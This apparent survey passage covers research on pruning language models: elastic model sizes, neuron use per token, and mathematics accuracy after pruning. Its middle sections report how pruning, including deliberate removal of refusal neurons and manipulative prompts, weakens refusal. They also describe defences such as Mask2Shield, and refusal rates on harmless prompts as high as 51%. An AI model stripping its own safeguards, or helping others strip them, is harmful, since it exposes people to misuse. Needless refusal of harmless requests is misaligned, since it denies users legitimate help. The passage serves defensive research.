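NVIDIA's *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead learns several model sizes at once. It first ranks the neurons and other units by importance. A small network called a router then learns how many of each to keep for each budget. A mask keeps every unit whose rank is within the chosen number, as described in *Nemotron Elastic* (2025), the method's forerunner. So the router learns the layer sizes, while the ranking determines which neurons are kept, and each smaller model is contained in the larger ones.

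They applied it to a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. A single run on 160 billion tokens produced versions with 23 and 12 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Original, 30 billion | 23 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.9% | 85.6% | 78.5% |
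| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 71.8% | 67.3% | 55.2% |

The smallest version lost 9 points in mathematics but about 16 in science and programming.

Masks over single weights can also be learned at this scale. *LEAP* (Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues, 2026) removed 50% or 60% of the weights from models with up to eight billion parameters. Average accuracy was 2.59 points higher than with the best method that prunes layer by layer. However, removing single weights leaves the layers at their full size.

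### Idle on one token, needed on another

Many neurons contribute almost nothing to a given token, but a neuron that is idle on one token may be essential on the next. If each token needed a random 21.5% of the neurons, fewer than 1% of the neurons would remain unneeded after 20 tokens. In practice, the selection isn't random and some neurons are needed far more often than others, but permanent deletion still has to work for every token.

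In November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token. For each token, the test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It then finds the smallest share that keeps the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. All four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, followed this pattern:

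| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the 2.9% limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise, which makes the limit stricter for them.

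Permanently deleting neurons does much more damage than skipping them token by token. When Huang and colleagues removed 20% of the heads and neurons from LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity rose from 12.18 to 14.39, which means loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by about 7%. Removing half raised loss by about 31%. In the largest Gemma 3 model, skipping 78.5% of the neurons on each token raises loss by 2.9%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the gap is large.

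Idle neurons don't automatically save computation either. To find the strongest activations, the model has to compute them all, which uses two of each neuron's three lists of weights. Skipping the third list, the outgoing weights, saves at most a third of the layer's work. Saving more requires predicting which neurons will matter before computing their activations. Models with experts, such as DeepSeekMoE-16B, do this coarsely, by choosing whole groups of neurons.

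### Refusal after pruning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and pruning can unintentionally weaken this training. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used structured pruning, removing 12.5% to 25% of the blocks along with all their neurons. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

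Not all the answers that replaced refusals were harmful. The team counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. The pruning also damaged many other abilities. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, produced readable structured data for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it. Nonsense answers would count as non-refusals even though they wouldn't help anyone do harm.

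Retraining can restore refusal, but the result depends on the training data. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples largely restored this behaviour, including the refusals of harmless prompts. After retraining without safety examples, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both refusal rates.

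Pruning can also spare the parts of a model that support refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested structured pruning at a ratio of 0.3 on LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The test prompts were worded to get around the models' safety training. When the method detected such a prompt, it protected the parts important for refusal. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with an ordinary pruning method using the same amount of computation. Because the protection depends on the prompt, the method doesn't produce one permanently smaller model.

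Other pruning methods make models refuse more often. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) targets unsafe behaviour, and its pruning raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights involved in harmful output. In tests where an attacker wrote the beginning of the model's reply, this increased refusals in models with alignment training but decreased them in models without it. The effect of pruning on refusal thus depends on how much it removes, which parts it removes, and how developers trained the model.

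### Mask2Shield

Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove neurons on purpose to stop it refusing. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, train models to keep refusing after such an attack. Each training step uses a pair of requests:

1. The model answers a harmful request while a mask switches off neurons associated with refusal. The loss rewards a refusal, so the model has to produce it with other neurons.
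2. The full model answers a harmless request. The loss compares its answer with that of a frozen copy of the original model.

The total loss is

$$L = 5\,L_{\text{refusal, masked}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{harmless, full}}.$$

After training, the mask is gone and all the neurons work again, so this use of pruning doesn't make the model smaller. The defence needs only 600 pairs, and most runs took less than an hour on one GPU.

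Ying and colleagues tested ten models with 313 harmful prompts. They chose the neurons to remove afresh for each defended model, so the results don't just reflect protection against losing the neurons masked in training. Successful attacks fell from between 80 and 279 to between 1 and 44. The table also gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without neuron removal:

| Model | Successful attacks, original | Successful attacks, defended | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, defended |
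|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 2 | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 35 | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 44 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 1 | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 30 | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 1 | 90.2% | 88.3% |

Gemma-7B's performance fell the most, by almost seven points in mathematics. It is also the only model in this table on which an earlier defence, SafeNeuron, did better, allowing 23 successful attacks.

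A control experiment shows that the choice of neurons matters here. On three models, training with the mask left between 2 and 7 successful attacks. Training with a random mask of the same size left between 103 and 217, almost as many as training with no mask (120 to 225). Without the second half of each training step, the models resisted the attacks about equally well, but between 27 and 73 of 100 answers to ordinary mathematics questions contained refusal phrases.

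The team also removed increasing shares of neurons from a defended Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most associated with refusal. One program counted successful attacks, and a second judged whether the answers were valid text:

| Neurons removed | Successful attacks out of 313 | Successful attacks, random neurons removed | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 100% |
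| 2% | 11 | 2 | 100% |
| 5% | 18 | 2 | 68% |
| 10% | 16 | 2 | 0% |

The number of successful attacks stopped rising at 10%, but by then the model no longer wrote valid text, so this isn't evidence that refusal returned. The first program still counted 16 of these answers as successes, so some of its other counts may also be too high.

Ying and colleagues tested the defence only against the removal of neurons, not against attackers who retrain the model or change its weights freely. They also tried a second method of removing neurons, on four separately trained models. On one set of harmful requests, this method succeeded 96% of the time on average against undefended models, but at most 6% of the time against the defended ones.

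### Resistance to manipulative prompts

A similar defence also helped against attacks that leave the model intact. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) gradually switches off neurons associated with refusal during fine-tuning, then restores them all at the end. The first test in the table removes neurons and scores how useful the model's answers to harmful requests are, from 0 to 1, counting the worst of five rounds for each request. The second averages the success rates of ten kinds of manipulative prompt on the unpruned model.

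| Model | Neuron removal, original | Neuron removal, defended | Manipulative prompts, original | Manipulative prompts, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The training data contained no manipulative prompts, but it did include 1,000 examples of better and worse answers from a safety dataset, so some of the gain may come from extra safety training. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4% on Gemma and stayed level or fell on the other models.

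Resistance to manipulative prompts doesn't guarantee resistance to pruning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence, on Llama-3-8B. It reduced the success rate of manipulative prompts to 16.1%, slightly better than their own method. But under another attack that removes neurons, Circuit Breaker scored 0.79, only slightly below the undefended model's 0.84, while their method scored 0.03.

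### Mathematics after pruning

Long mathematical reasoning is a demanding test of a pruned model, because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, pruned reasoning models in September 2026 by removing single weights, not neurons, without any retraining. They compared several kinds of selection data. One was ordinary web text. Another was the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, with more weight on the steps that mattered most in correct solutions and less on those that mattered most in wrong ones. These are the accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, with the Wanda pruning method:

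| Model size | Unpruned | 40% removed, web text | 40% removed, own solutions | 50% removed, web text | 50% removed, own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 80.2% | 60.6% | 70.2% | 37.8% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | 88.6% | 70.2% | 86.2% | 30.0% | 71.6% |
| 14 billion | 91.4% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 77.2% | 85.2% |

With suitable selection data, the two larger models lost only two to four points at 40% sparsity. The choice of selection data changed scores by up to 42 points, far more than the choice of pruning rule usually does after retraining. However, when the 7-billion-parameter model was pruned with another method, SparseGPT, it solved about 46% of the problems with 70% of its weights removed but less than 5% with 80% removed.

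Pruning also made the models take longer to finish. The smallest model wrote an average of 4,072 tokens per answer before pruning and 8,101 after SparseGPT removed half of its weights using the model's own solutions. In 16% of cases, the pruned model ran to roughly the maximum length without stopping. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table took 8.5 minutes to run the whole test before pruning and 49 minutes with half of its weights removed, even with the better selection data.

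Removing whole blocks does far more damage to mathematics. Dhoka and colleagues measured how much of their small models' original GSM8K score survived, first without retraining and then after training on up to 4.48 million tokens:

| Model | Blocks removed | No retraining | 1 million tokens | 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 21% | 29% |
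| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Even this may overstate the recovery, because the retraining data included GSM8K's training problems. The smallest *Star Elastic* model kept 89% of its parent's AIME score, but Taghibakhshi and colleagues started from a much larger model and trained on about 36,000 times as many tokens.
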